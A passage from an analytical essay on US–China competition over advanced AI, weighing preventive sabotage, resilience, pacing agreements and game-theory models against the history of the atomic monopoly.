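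This would change two of the conditions for a preventive strike. A resilient industry gives an attacker less to gain. Good defences against Chinese AI weapons would also leave the United States with less to lose if China got ahead, and so less reason to attack. In the earlier worked example with a war cost of 5, the declining state fights if the rival's later chance of winning is 0.5 and waits if it is 0.15. Defences that lowered that chance from 0.5 to 0.15 would prevent the war without any promise from the rival. But each side might see the other's defences as preparation for an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of fortified data centres could cause alarm.

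Mazarr's own proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, also emphasizes resilience. He would hide and disperse parts of the AI industry, harden others, and prepare society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. He also wants better intelligence about Chinese progress and enough investment to keep the United States from falling far behind. For reassurance, Washington and Beijing would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would avoid using new capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. *Demonstrating Restraint*, a February 2026 paper, also examines how a state with advanced AI could convince rivals that it would not overrun them.

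Because reassurance addresses the commitment problem itself, it is both the most direct remedy and the hardest to apply. Mazarr concedes that promises alone could not overcome the distrust between Washington and Beijing. Conduct is more convincing than words, but the history of the atomic monopoly suggests the difference is small. American restraint may have made Stalin less afraid of an attack, but he was still not content to stay behind in atomic weapons.

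Proposals to slow AI development affect how fast power shifts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law for the leading American laboratories. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the government could block risky training runs, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. Amodei does not want a general pause. In their essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough.

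The waiting period would interrupt intelligence recursion, the process in which each generation of AI quickly builds the next. This would give a Chinese official who feared an American leap some reason to be relieved, but an American official might worry about losing the country's advantage. The American lead is about seven months, and three waits of 60 days could use up most of it if Chinese companies did not wait too. Pacing by both countries would avoid this problem, but each would need to check the other, and Altman and Brockman's limits would depend on measurements that only the laboratory can make.

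The US–China channel is the obvious place to discuss such an arrangement. Trump and Xi agreed on it in May, and the two governments were then preparing their first formal talks on AI safety for mid-September, with AI-directed cyberattacks on the agenda, according to a Reuters report cited by 蕃新聞. Stokes thought the best likely outcome was that both sides would call the talks constructive. He and his colleague Daniel Remler had also urged Trump to discuss military AI with Xi, according to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), because the two countries could agree on ways to prevent accidents without limiting their weapons much. A channel does not let either government verify what the other is doing, but if a training run fails or a network goes down, a government that suspects sabotage could ask about it before retaliating.

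### What games and exercises have tested

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries racing to develop AGI. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk and produces a riskier kind of AGI. Exactly one country develops AGI. It receives a payoff A, and the other receives a payoff B, which reflects the benefits of adopting the technology later.

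The following version uses invented numbers and simplifies the odds. A is 10 and B is 2. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, it is certain to be first. Risky AGI lowers both countries' payoffs by c, whoever builds it. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| Cost of risky AGI (c) | This country's pace | If the other keeps to baseline | If the other accelerates |
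|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Baseline | 6 | −1 |
| 3 | Accelerated | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | Baseline | 6 | −3 |
| 5 | Accelerated | 5 | 1 |

When c is 3, accelerating is better whatever the other country does, so both accelerate and get 3 each, although both would have had 6 at the baseline pace. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. When c is 5, a country does best by going slowly if it trusts the other to do the same, but it will still accelerate if it expects the other to. The incentives change at c = 4, half the difference between A and B. Abraham and colleagues similarly find that countries race when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, and that when the risk is greater they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

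The model is useful for understanding what pacing agreements require, but it is of little use for predicting attacks because neither country in it can attack. It also assumes that the two countries are in the same position and share beliefs about benefits and risks. Washington and Moscow differed in most respects in 1946, and both ended up with the bomb.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does include attacks. Its first model is a game that the United States and China play only once. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but sabotage is the dominant choice, meaning that it gives a country a higher payoff whatever the other does, so they sabotage each other. This is weak support for MAIM, because in a game played once neither country can wait to see whether the other races before deciding to sabotage it, so the threat of sabotage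 cannot deter racing. The result describes a world in which deterrence has already failed. It also depends on the payoffs, since sabotage would not be the better choice if it carried a large enough risk of war.

Exercises with people can include hesitation and argument, which these models leave out. In RAND's Day After AGI series, participants act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the president's most senior security advisers, and recommend a response to a sudden development in AI. In the 2025 exercise about a Chinese crash programme, their recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, and that depended on what they took AGI to be. RAND found that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

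That finding agrees with Burdette and Demelash's view that beliefs about a lasting advantage make an attack more likely. Kennan argued that a democracy finds preventive war hard because so many officials must take part, but the participants who felt the most urgency wanted to skip that process. Such exercises simulate only the American side, so they give no evidence about how Beijing would interpret an aggressive American response.

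### How each side uses the atomic monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Russell's proposal, and American thinking about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, to show that fear of a rising rival leads people to contemplate extreme measures. Both examples support that point, but not the stronger claim that when a rival races for a monopoly, "states will not sit by quietly". The United States, which Russell was urging to act, did sit by while the Soviet Union built its bomb, and it left China's programme alone too. But American restraint in the 1940s is not good evidence against MAIM either, because sabotaging an AI project would be a much smaller undertaking than the war Truman would have had to fight.

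Russell's ultimatum over inspection is closer to MAIM than *Superintelligence Strategy* makes it appear, since the paper also proposes that a threat, in this case of sabotage, could give states the leverage to demand inspections. No government tried Russell's version, so nobody knows whether Stalin would have given in, and we cannot use the precedent to predict whether Beijing or Washington would.

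They also describe the nuclear age as an attempt at monopoly that gave way to mutual deterrence. That order of events is right, but the monopoly ended because the Soviet Union caught up, not because of a threat of sabotage. A state that is behind today might prefer to do the same, by theft, by copying published methods or by continuing to build.

Mazarr calls guaranteed retaliation the true source of nuclear peace in the Cold War, but between 1945 and 1949 the Soviet Union had no atomic weapons with which to retaliate. The Red Army's ability to overrun Western Europe provided some deterrence, which fits his advice to prepare many kinds of retaliation better than it fits his account of MAD. His claim that senior leaders always recognised the futility of large-scale nuclear strikes is too strong, since Eisenhower privately wondered in 1953 whether Americans might have a duty to start a war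 at the best moment. Frelinger and Mueller take inspiration from the developments that later stabilised the nuclear rivalry, but the main one, forces on both sides that could survive an attack, did not exist during the monopoly.

At the September event, Stokes compared the task facing officials to that of an earlier generation who learned about nuclear weapons and worked backwards from the science to the policy. The best example from the monopoly years is the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which recommended international control.
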